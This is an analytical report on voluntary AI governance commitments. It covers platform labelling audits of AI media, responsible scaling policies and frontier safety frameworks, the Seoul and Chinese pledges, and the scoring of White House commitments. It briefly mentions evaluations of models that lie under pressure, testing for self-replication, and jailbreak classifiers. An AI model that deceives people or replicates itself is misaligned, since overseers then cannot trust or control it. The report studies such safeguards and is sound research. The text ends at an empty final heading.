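The lack of a recognised benchmark for watermarks weakens the EU's checks. National authorities can demand a signatory's documentation and access to its detector, but for now companies test their marks against their own benchmarks. The second draft required providers to add a watermark that anyone could read, but the final text makes this one of several options, according to the law firm Freshfields.

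### What companies reported

Eighteen organisations supported the Partnership's framework, and each agreed to publish a case study. The first ten appeared in March 2024. OpenAI described how it was building disclosure into every image from its generator, DALL-E, and TikTok described its new labelling policies. The case studies are companies' accounts of their own work, but some also contain serious arguments against simple labels.

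Meta argued that AI will soon play a part in most of what people see online, according to the Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content*, so a label that marks any use of AI would be little help. Google reported in the Partnership's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure* that a bare "made with AI" label can make it harder for users to judge whether content is trustworthy. The Partnership responded by recommending a clearer definition of which AI edits matter, such as making a politician appear to say something they never said. These concerns are a good reason not to label every colour correction, but a much weaker reason to leave a wholly synthetic photograph unlabelled.

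In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to all 27 signatories of the Munich accord and asked what specific actions they had taken on each numbered commitment. It asked companies that had also made the White House promises, such as Amazon and Google, about those promises too. Twelve companies replied.

The replies varied widely in detail. Schrantz (2025), answering for Amazon, wrote that the company put invisible watermarks into the output of its image and video models and added C2PA metadata to the images. Google reported that, under the White House provenance commitment, it had extended its watermarking tool, SynthID, from images and audio to text and video, joined C2PA's steering committee, and begun requiring advertisers to disclose digitally altered or generated material in election ads. It also listed the Munich accord as a step towards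 the White House commitment, and pointed to an update it had already published on its progress under the accord. The chip designer Arm described its work on hardware that supports provenance records. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, sent a link on the day it received the question.

*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (Brennan Center, 2025) rates companies only on the Munich accord, though other researchers have scored the White House commitments. It combines the twelve replies with progress updates on the accord's website and letters that signatories sent to Senator Mark Warner in 2024. While 85% of the companies had written to Warner, fewer than half had used either of the other two opportunities to report. Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported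 in all three ways.

These figures measure only what companies reported. The Brennan Center accepted every claim as true and rated a commitment as unmet if a company did not mention it. Companies that filed no report account for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings in its *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). A company that watermarked everything but filed no report would therefore have scored worse than one that did little but sent a detailed letter.

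The Brennan Center acknowledged that it could not verify the companies' progress, and blamed the accord for giving civil society no role, setting no common metrics and providing for no audits. It recommended that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, and concluded that voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable regulation. The review's own inability to verify progress is strong evidence for the audit recommendation, but its conclusion about regulation has less support because it did not compare the accord with any regulation.

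### Counting the labels

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms label AI-generated media. For its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

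Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the files Indicator posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform.

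Files from the companies' own tools should have been easy to label, since the developers could mark every one at the source. People who want to deceive are likely to choose tools that add no marks, or to remove them, so the labelling rate for deceptive content is probably lower than the audits found. The samples are also small, and one publication made and posted all the files. Makeinfluence's *Content Credentials (C2PA)* (2026) repeats TikTok's announcement that it has labelled over three billion videos. That figure does not contradict the audits, because nobody knows how many AI videos TikTok missed.

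A California law that also came into force on 2 August 2026 requires large providers of generative AI to offer a public detector. In a third test that month, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen companies and found no dedicated public detector at seven, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. In 243 tests of the available detectors, only one detector identified all the images from its own company's tool. The EU's transition period was still running for older systems, so a missing detector was not necessarily a breach of EU law, but California's law gave companies of this size no such delay.

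### Pledge, standard or law

Google, LinkedIn, Meta and TikTok all signed the Munich accord, yet their platforms' labelling rates in March 2026 ranged from 14% to 67%, so signing a pledge does not explain which posts received labels. The accord covers only deceptive election content, so leaving an AI-generated picture of a beach unlabelled does not break it. But Google, LinkedIn and Meta had each said in 2024 that they would help users recognise AI-generated media in general.

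Membership in C2PA, the standards body, does not explain the pattern either. Meta sits on its steering committee, but Indicator found no sign that the meta.ai tool added C2PA records to images and videos. Meta may still have kept its White House promise by using watermarks, because the text allowed either method.

Labelling is best explained by whether one product writes a mark that another product reads and displays. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the news-industry standards body IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every OpenAI file in the March audit. OpenAI owns none of these platforms, so labelling did not require common ownership. Common ownership did not guarantee labelling either, since Google and Meta missed output from their own tools in October. Of the five instruments, the C2PA standard explains most of the observed practice because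 it gives unrelated companies a common format. However, adopting the standard does not guarantee a visible label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

Product integration therefore mattered more than the pledge, but the pledges may have encouraged some of the integration. Google joined C2PA's steering committee after making its White House promise, and TikTok adopted the standard in May 2024, three months after the Munich signing. Both companies also had other reasons to support C2PA. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, included a labelling duty, and C2PA was gaining members anyway. OpenAI's marks on DALL-E images fulfil the Partnership's framework, the White House commitments and the Munich accord, so they cannot show which of these, if any, made a difference. Nobody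 ran a comparable audit before the pledges.

The law's effect is easier to see for text, because the White House provenance commitment covered only audio and visual content and the Partnership's framework focused on the same kinds of media. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in August 2026, as the EU duty took effect, Anthropic set out how it would mark text written by its Claude models. Indicator found that some companies promised to watermark content only after the EU and California laws had started to apply. The law therefore seems to have moved companies that had not acted on their own, though Google was already watermarking some text by January 2025.

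However, the EU's code leaves the weakest step voluntary for platforms. It requires AI providers to mark content but only encourages signatories that run a social network or search engine to preserve the metadata in what users post. Even if Meta marks every image at the source, Instagram could strip the metadata or not show it without breaking that part of the code. Indicator's three audits all predate the end of the transition period on 2 December 2026. A sharp rise in Instagram's labelling rate in the next audit would most likely be due to better marking at the source, while a rate still near 14% would suggest that the problem is the platform.

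## Safety frameworks: from one laboratory's policy to a pledge by twenty companies

Safety frameworks apply earlier than labels, which cover what a model produces in use. They address whether a company may finish and release the model at all. Neither a government nor an industry body originated the idea, but both kinds of convener took it up, and who did what is fairly clear from the dates.

### An evaluator's idea and its first adopter

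METR is a non-profit that tests whether AI models have abilities that could cause severe harm. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it was advising several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies, where "scaling" means making models more capable. In such a policy, a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities its current protections can handle, and at what point it would stop until the protections improve.

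According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good policy covers five things:

- limits, meaning the test results that would make further scaling unsafe;
- the protections the developer needs to contain the risk;
- evaluation procedures that catch early warning signs;
- the response, including whether the developer is prepared to pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders can verify what happens and the developer cannot quietly rewrite the policy.

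METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop all users, including its own staff, from getting that help. It would also have to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, because a thief could get around the restrictions. If the developer could not control its users, it would have to stop anyone from using the model, even internally. If its security was weak, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

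METR hoped its proposal would win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would stop if tests found dangerous abilities and continue if they did not, so neither side had to give up its view of how dangerous AI is. The compromise depends on accurate tests, but METR acknowledged that the science of testing was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

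METR also worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It therefore suggested a clause that would let a developer keep scaling if rivals posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other remedies, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation.

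Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's public explanation. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and wrote in the policy that it had designed the commitments in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing.

Anthropic defined a set of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous organisms. Level 1 is for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own models of the time at Level 2, because any help they gave with weapons was unreliable or no better than a search engine's. Level 3 covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show some ability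 to act on their own. Each level has its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if its models' capabilities advanced faster than those safeguards.

The Level 2 safeguards overlapped heavily with the White House commitments of two months earlier, as Anthropic acknowledged. Level 3 went further. Anthropic had promised the White House to red-team its models, and its own policy added a promise not to release a Level 3 model if expert red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse.

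### A British endorsement and two more frameworks

The British government took up the idea within weeks. In September 2023 its Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A later government statement to Parliament also lists Inflection.

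On the same day, the government published its own paper recommending "responsible capability scaling", under which companies would state in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of dangerous ability they would slow down or pause. The government said that several companies were already doing this and that its paper was a point of reference, not mandatory policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British request, Anthropic welcomed the endorsement and described its own policy as unilateral.

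OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would score each model in several categories of risk, such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, before and after adding safeguards. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), it could release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that score was "high" or lower.

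Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explained that the company had identified the minimum abilities a model would need to play a role in severe harm, and would run tests often enough to get a warning before a model reached them. The company said it was following the approach the British government called responsible capability scaling. It described the framework as exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

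The Seoul summit may have affected when Google DeepMind published its framework. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework in Seoul the following week. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, hoped that the company had been rushing to publish something before the summit and would share more detail soon.

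### The Seoul promises

The British and South Korean governments turned a practice of three laboratories into a pledge by sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories had until the next summit, in France, to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks". Each company would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it had chosen them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

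The text published by the UK government has close counterparts to METR's limits, protections, evaluation and response, but is weaker on accountability. Companies have to explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing their models and their compliance, so a company could keep this promise by saying that no outsiders do. They may also withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk, if the harm of publishing it outweighs the benefit to society. However, the signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", a higher standard than most frameworks have met.

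The governments added a deadline and many more companies. METR could advise a developer, and Anthropic could hope competitors would copy it, but neither had an obvious way to get sixteen companies to make the same promise with the same deadline.

The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. On a strict reading, a company whose best model trails the leaders has promised to publish a framework but nothing about how it handles that model. This may explain why some signatories made little effort. MLex (2025) reported that the four later signatories, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025.

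### From a test result to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the threshold that Anthropic applied when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

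Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had outside experts red-team it on biological weapons. They found that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before and substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, according to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025). Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out. Its policy therefore required the stricter standard, which applies unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

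Level 3 safeguards therefore came into force. Some limit what users can get from the model. Anthropic runs separate programs, called classifiers, that screen the model's use in real time and block dangerous material. More powerful classifiers then check for jailbreaks, especially any single technique that would unlock most questions in a dangerous subject. Other safeguards protect the model's weights. Techzim counted more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a cap on the rate at which data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic then reran the biology prompts that had produced harmful answers and reported that the safeguards blocked all of them.

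Anthropic had started on these safeguards before it needed them. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require Level 3, but the company expected a later one to, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The framework appears to have changed what the company built and when, though most of the evidence is Anthropic's own account. The case is not evidence that the Seoul summit influenced Anthropic, because the company had adopted its safety levels eight months earlier. It also did not test the promise to halt, since the safeguards were ready and Anthropic released the model.

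### The Frontier Model Forum's manuals

According to its publications list, the Frontier Model Forum published its first brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024, fourteen months after Anthropic's policy and half a year after the Seoul commitments. A brief on thresholds followed on 7 February 2025, the day the four new companies joined those commitments. The Forum's five longer technical reports, published between April 2025 and February 2026, cover testing for dangerous abilities, risk categories and thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and advanced cyber risks.

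The Forum therefore added detail to a norm that already existed. Its November brief came out three months before the Paris deadline, when three of the Forum's six members (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) still had to write their frameworks. The brief may have helped them, but there is no public evidence that they used it.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says that a broader conversation informed its approach, and a footnote cites the British government's paper, METR, Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, and the Forum's technical reports. The footnote is unusual written evidence that an industry forum's output reached the people who write a laboratory's policy, but it does not show which sources, if any, changed a particular threshold.

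METR has stayed involved, publishing sample frameworks and giving technical help to the European AI Office. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The Seoul signatories appointed no checker, so the nearest thing to one is METR's public list of frameworks, although METR notes that listing a framework does not mean endorsing it. METR also depends to some extent on the companies for access to their models and free use of them.

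### Twelve of twenty

METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists none from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. The other two signatories published narrower documents. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung wrote a safety framework for on-device AI. Inflection's absence is odd because it had published a safety policy at the British government's request in 2023.

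The number does not appear to have grown since, but the text of the existing frameworks has changed. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. By July its main chapters covered risk reports, outside review and a safety roadmap, and an appendix contained notes on the safety levels. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier of capability levels to catch less extreme risks earlier, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that the company later updated.

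METR also recorded which elements each framework contained. The table shows four of these elements as of December 2025. "Full capability testing" means that the company intends its tests to bring out everything a model can do. A weaker test could make a dangerous model look safe.

| Company | When it published | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Full capability testing |
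|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, before Seoul | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | By 8 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | By 8 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | By 8 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | By 8 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
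| xAI | By 8 February 2025, as a draft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Magic | After Seoul | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Naver | After Seoul | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | After Seoul | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | After Seoul | No | No | No | No |
| Total | | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The signatories' core promise at Seoul was to halt both development and deployment if safeguards failed. Only six of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting both, so six of the twenty signatories had put the whole promise into a published policy.

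Cohere's framework is the thinnest, with none of the four elements in the table. It deals mainly with harms that business customers already face, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory decisions. Nvidia's also focuses on risks in particular uses. Naver's has no capability thresholds and is the only one of the twelve without security measures for model weights. All twelve describe some safeguards, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the policy, which are probably the easiest parts to write.

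### How much a threshold says

A "yes" in METR's table means that a framework includes an element, even if the element is vague. For example, G42's biological threshold applies when a model could "facilitate biological security threats", a description broad enough to cover a good textbook. G42's framework gives a better definition elsewhere, describing a person with only introductory biology experience developing a weapon.

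That person appears, with variations, in the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The companies differ more on what they compare the model with. OpenAI asks whether the model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI. Amazon asks whether the model adds to other publicly available research and tools. Unlike OpenAI's fixed baseline, Amazon's could rise as public tools improve, so a model that would have crossed Amazon's threshold in 2025 might not cross it in 2027.

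xAI mostly uses numbers. Its model has to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry before release. It also has to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. An outsider with access to the tests could check both numbers. But a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time would pass, so a precise threshold can still be a lax one.

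Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The criteria came partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also objected to phrases such as "may consider" in passages about pausing development, because no one could show that a company had broken a promise only to consider a pause.

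Some companies also consider competitors' models when judging the risk of releasing their own. Google DeepMind considers whether another company's public model has the same abilities with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but Stelling and colleagues regard the practice as a danger because, if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

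Stelling and colleagues rated only the companies' documents, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. The low scores also partly reflect how young the field is, since aviation and nuclear power, the standard of comparison, have had decades to develop their rules. Comparing the companies with one another is more informative. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so most of them could do considerably better by adopting commitments that a competitor has already made.

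### How many frameworks Seoul produced

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused them, though the approaching summit may have led Google DeepMind to publish sooner. The other nine frameworks came after the pledge, and five of them are the best evidence that a forum changed what companies published.

METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered only three policies. By 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit opened, METR also listed Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It is unlikely to be a coincidence that five companies in two countries finished the same kind of document in time for a deadline they had all accepted.

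Microsoft's record helps to separate the effect of the Seoul commitments from that of the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft helped to found the Forum in July 2023 and answered the British request that October, but was not among the three companies in METR's comparison the following summer. It had not produced a framework after more than a year in the Forum, even though a government had also informally asked for one. It produced one within nine months of signing the Seoul commitments, which set a deadline. The two effects are harder to separate for Amazon and Meta, which had also answered the British request, because they joined the Forum in the same month as they signed the commitments.

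By early 2025 three leading competitors had frameworks, so not having one was starting to look careless. The EU was also drafting a code under which developers would need one. These pressures might have led Microsoft, Amazon and Meta to adopt frameworks within a year or so even without the pledge, in which case it mainly affected when they did so.

Magic's framework was probably not a result of the pledge. Magic did not sign the Seoul commitments until 7 February 2025, and it seems to have published its framework before then, because METR's index appears to list companies in order of publication and places Magic before all five of the February group. Naver, which had signed in Seoul, comes next in the index. Cohere and Nvidia published their frameworks while xAI's was still a draft. By a reasonable estimate, the pledge accounts for the existence, or at least the timing, of five to eight of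 the twelve frameworks. The lower figure counts only the February group, and the higher one adds Naver, Cohere and Nvidia.

The pledge had less effect on what the documents contain. All three of the earlier frameworks have every element that METR looked for, including the four in the table, but only three of the nine later ones do. Selection explains part of the gap, because companies that wrote a framework before anyone asked were likely to take it more seriously. Some of the later publishers may also have had little to write about if their models were well behind the frontier. But that is a weak excuse for Amazon and xAI, neither of which had published conditions for halting development by December 2025.

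### The Chinese commitments

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen Seoul signatories, although the organisers had approached others before the summit. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024).

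Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one because their wording is so similar. In both texts, companies promised to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and assign people to manage the risks. But the Chinese text lacks the central part of the Seoul commitments.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
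|---|---|---|
| Convener | British and South Korean governments | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which a ministry guides |
| Signatories | 16 companies, later 20 | 17 companies |
| Thresholds | Levels of risk that would be intolerable without safeguards | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if safeguards fail | No such promise |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclosure of safety measures, with no deadline |
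| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights | Protection of training data, users' data and infrastructure |
| Openly released models | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |

The tests differ too. The Chinese signatories promised to prioritize a model's reliability in areas such as education, healthcare, finance and law. Their text does not mention weapons or cyberattacks by users, though it does commit them to research on "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. Singer suggests that thresholds for stopping may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show it was embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies.

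Both the British and the Chinese texts present companies as regulating themselves, but the Chinese alliance is only partly an industry association. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced the commitments. Singer describes the alliance as guided by the ministry, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as part of the academy. It is closer to a government-convened forum than to the Frontier Model Forum, whose board consists of company executives.

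This official backing may give the Chinese text more weight than its wording suggests. In 2019 and 2020, working groups in the alliance made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline, which Singer says laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company could therefore reasonably read the 2024 commitments as a sign that regulation will follow.

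Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris and publish frameworks. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the summit. They and Zhipu are the only companies that made both sets of promises, and all three are among the six signatories for which METR found no framework. The other fourteen Chinese signatories never promised to publish one, so outsiders have no comparable document to look for.

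## Scoring the White House commitments

The commitments the White House announced in July 2023 cover much more of a laboratory's work than the Seoul promise, most of which a company could keep by writing one document and following it. They range from computer security to research on discrimination. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

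That could be the best evidence so far that an industry-convened forum changes what laboratories do, or the Forum's members might have scored well anyway.

### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is a short document with eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments remained in place after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

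Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators. The table shows the number of indicators for each commitment and the sixteen companies' average score.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models with their own staff and outside experts for weapons risks, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and bias | 3 | 35% |
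| Information sharing | Join a forum on safety standards; share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Model weights | Keep unreleased weights secure, restrict access and watch for insider threats | 3 | 23% |
| Outside reports of flaws | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Labelling | Develop provenance or watermarking systems for audio and visual content | 4 | 92% |
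| Public reports | Publish the abilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests of major new models | 7 | 64% |
| Societal risks | Support safety research, privacy, child protection and trust and safety teams | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change; support public education | 3 | 35% |

In the July text, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the frontier would therefore have promised very little about its own models. Eight more companies signed in September, most of them well behind the frontier. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model. The White House also added a clause recognising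 that companies' responsibilities differ with their role in developing AI, but did not specify which responsibilities went with which role. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

### What a one and a zero mean

Wang and colleagues took each indicator from the text of the commitments and wrote criteria for scoring it. They judged each company on its flagship model or system, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used only information that the company itself had released. Two of the researchers independently scored all sixteen companies on all thirty indicators, making 480 judgements each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the other 117. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

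A score of 1 means the researchers found public documents showing the company had done what the excerpt describes. A score of 0 means they found no such documents, or the documents they found did not meet their criteria. A 0 does not necessarily mean the company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reports, as the researchers read them, required companies to publish anything. A laboratory that guarded its model weights well but said nothing publicly about it would score 0 on all three security indicators.

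Salesforce reported nineteen internal red-teaming exercises but scored 0 for internal red-teaming because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. No company scored a point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI literacy, but the researchers judged that the fund dealt with what AI can do and left out its nature, limitations and impact. A more lenient scorer might have given both companies the point.

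A score of 1 does not prove good conduct, because it depends on the company's own account and the researchers did not subtract points for conduct that conflicted with the commitment. They credited Meta with protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Outside critics judged some of the same programmes less favourably. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points on that commitment, citing a 2023 document as evidence that the bounty did cover them. Transformer reported that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied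 but excluded jailbreaks. Neither Transformer nor Wang and colleagues found evidence that Microsoft or Meta tested for self-replication. Meta told Transformer that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

### From 25 points to four

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%). It earned 3 of 3 on red-teaming, 4 of 4 on information sharing, 2 of 3 on model weights, 2 of 2 on outside reports of flaws, 4 of 4 on labelling, 5 of 7 on public reports, 3 of 4 on societal risks and 2 of 3 on society's greatest challenges. Apple scored lowest, with 4 of 30 (13.3%). It earned one point for information sharing, one for public reports and two for societal risks. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while all the other companies had signed at least fifteen months before.

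This method gives the seven indicators on public reports more than three times the weight of the two on outside reports of flaws. If all eight commitments counted equally, OpenAI would score 85% and Apple 11%.

The study's average for all companies is 52% in the abstract on the journal's page, 54% in the abstract of the conference paper and 53.3% in the body of that paper. The last figure is the most reliable, because the individual scores in the summary chart add up to 256 out of 480 points, or 53.3%.

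The figures for model weights also conflict. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their abstract and say that eleven companies scored zero, but their detailed scores, used for the averages in the table above, give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which received all three points by default because the researchers concluded that it does not develop frontier models. Their list of eleven zeros still includes it. Without those three points, the sixteen companies have 8 of a possible 48 points, or 17%. That figure describes the evidence better, since Palantir had not shown that it protected any weights.

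Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored 2 of 3 on this commitment, and Amazon and Google each scored 1. Meta was the only Forum member to score 0. It releases the weights of its main models openly, which makes securing them less relevant, although the promise still applied before release. Some companies probably have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret, but at least one company disclosed something on each of the three indicators. A company can therefore reveal that it has a programme for detecting insider threats, for example, without helping a thief much.

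The 92% for labelling is too high for a similar reason. Eight of the sixteen companies received all four points because their flagship models produced no audio or images. The other eight averaged about 84%. The points are for building marks and working on standards, so Meta could receive all four even though Instagram labelled only 14% of the images in Indicator's March 2026 audit.

### Six members at the top

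Among the Forum's members, OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The six members averaged 74.4%. The other ten companies averaged 40.7%, and IBM scored highest among them at 53%.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring itself. Companies received one point for sharing non-public safety information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum received both points because of their membership. Inflection belonged to the Partnership on AI but received neither point, because the researchers saw no sign that the Partnership's members exchange private information. IBM and Salesforce each received one of the two points for belonging to another industry group, the AI Alliance.

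These points fairly measure follow-through, since the companies had promised to join such a forum. They are a weaker measure of how much information the members exchanged, because the members did not sign the Forum's information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the cutoff for evidence. The points also cannot help show that joining the Forum improved a company's conduct in other areas.

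The detailed scores make it possible to recalculate the gap without them. The table also shows the result after removing the labelling commitment, on which companies without audio or image models received points by default. Most of those companies were outside the Forum.

| Indicators counted | Forum members (6) | Other signatories (10) | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 20 to 25 points, average 74.4% | 4 to 16 points, average 40.7% | 33.8 percentage points |
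| 28, without the two on sharing information | 18 to 23 points, average 72.6% | 4 to 15 points, average 42.1% | 30.5 percentage points |
| 24, without labelling as well | 14 to 19 points, average 68.1% | 4 to 11 points, average 34.6% | 33.5 percentage points |

The lowest-scoring member stays ahead of the highest-scoring non-member in all three calculations. It still leads, by 13 points to 11 out of 22, when the last calculation leaves out the disputed commitment on outside reports of flaws. Rewarding membership therefore explains only a small part of the pattern.

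### Why members scored higher

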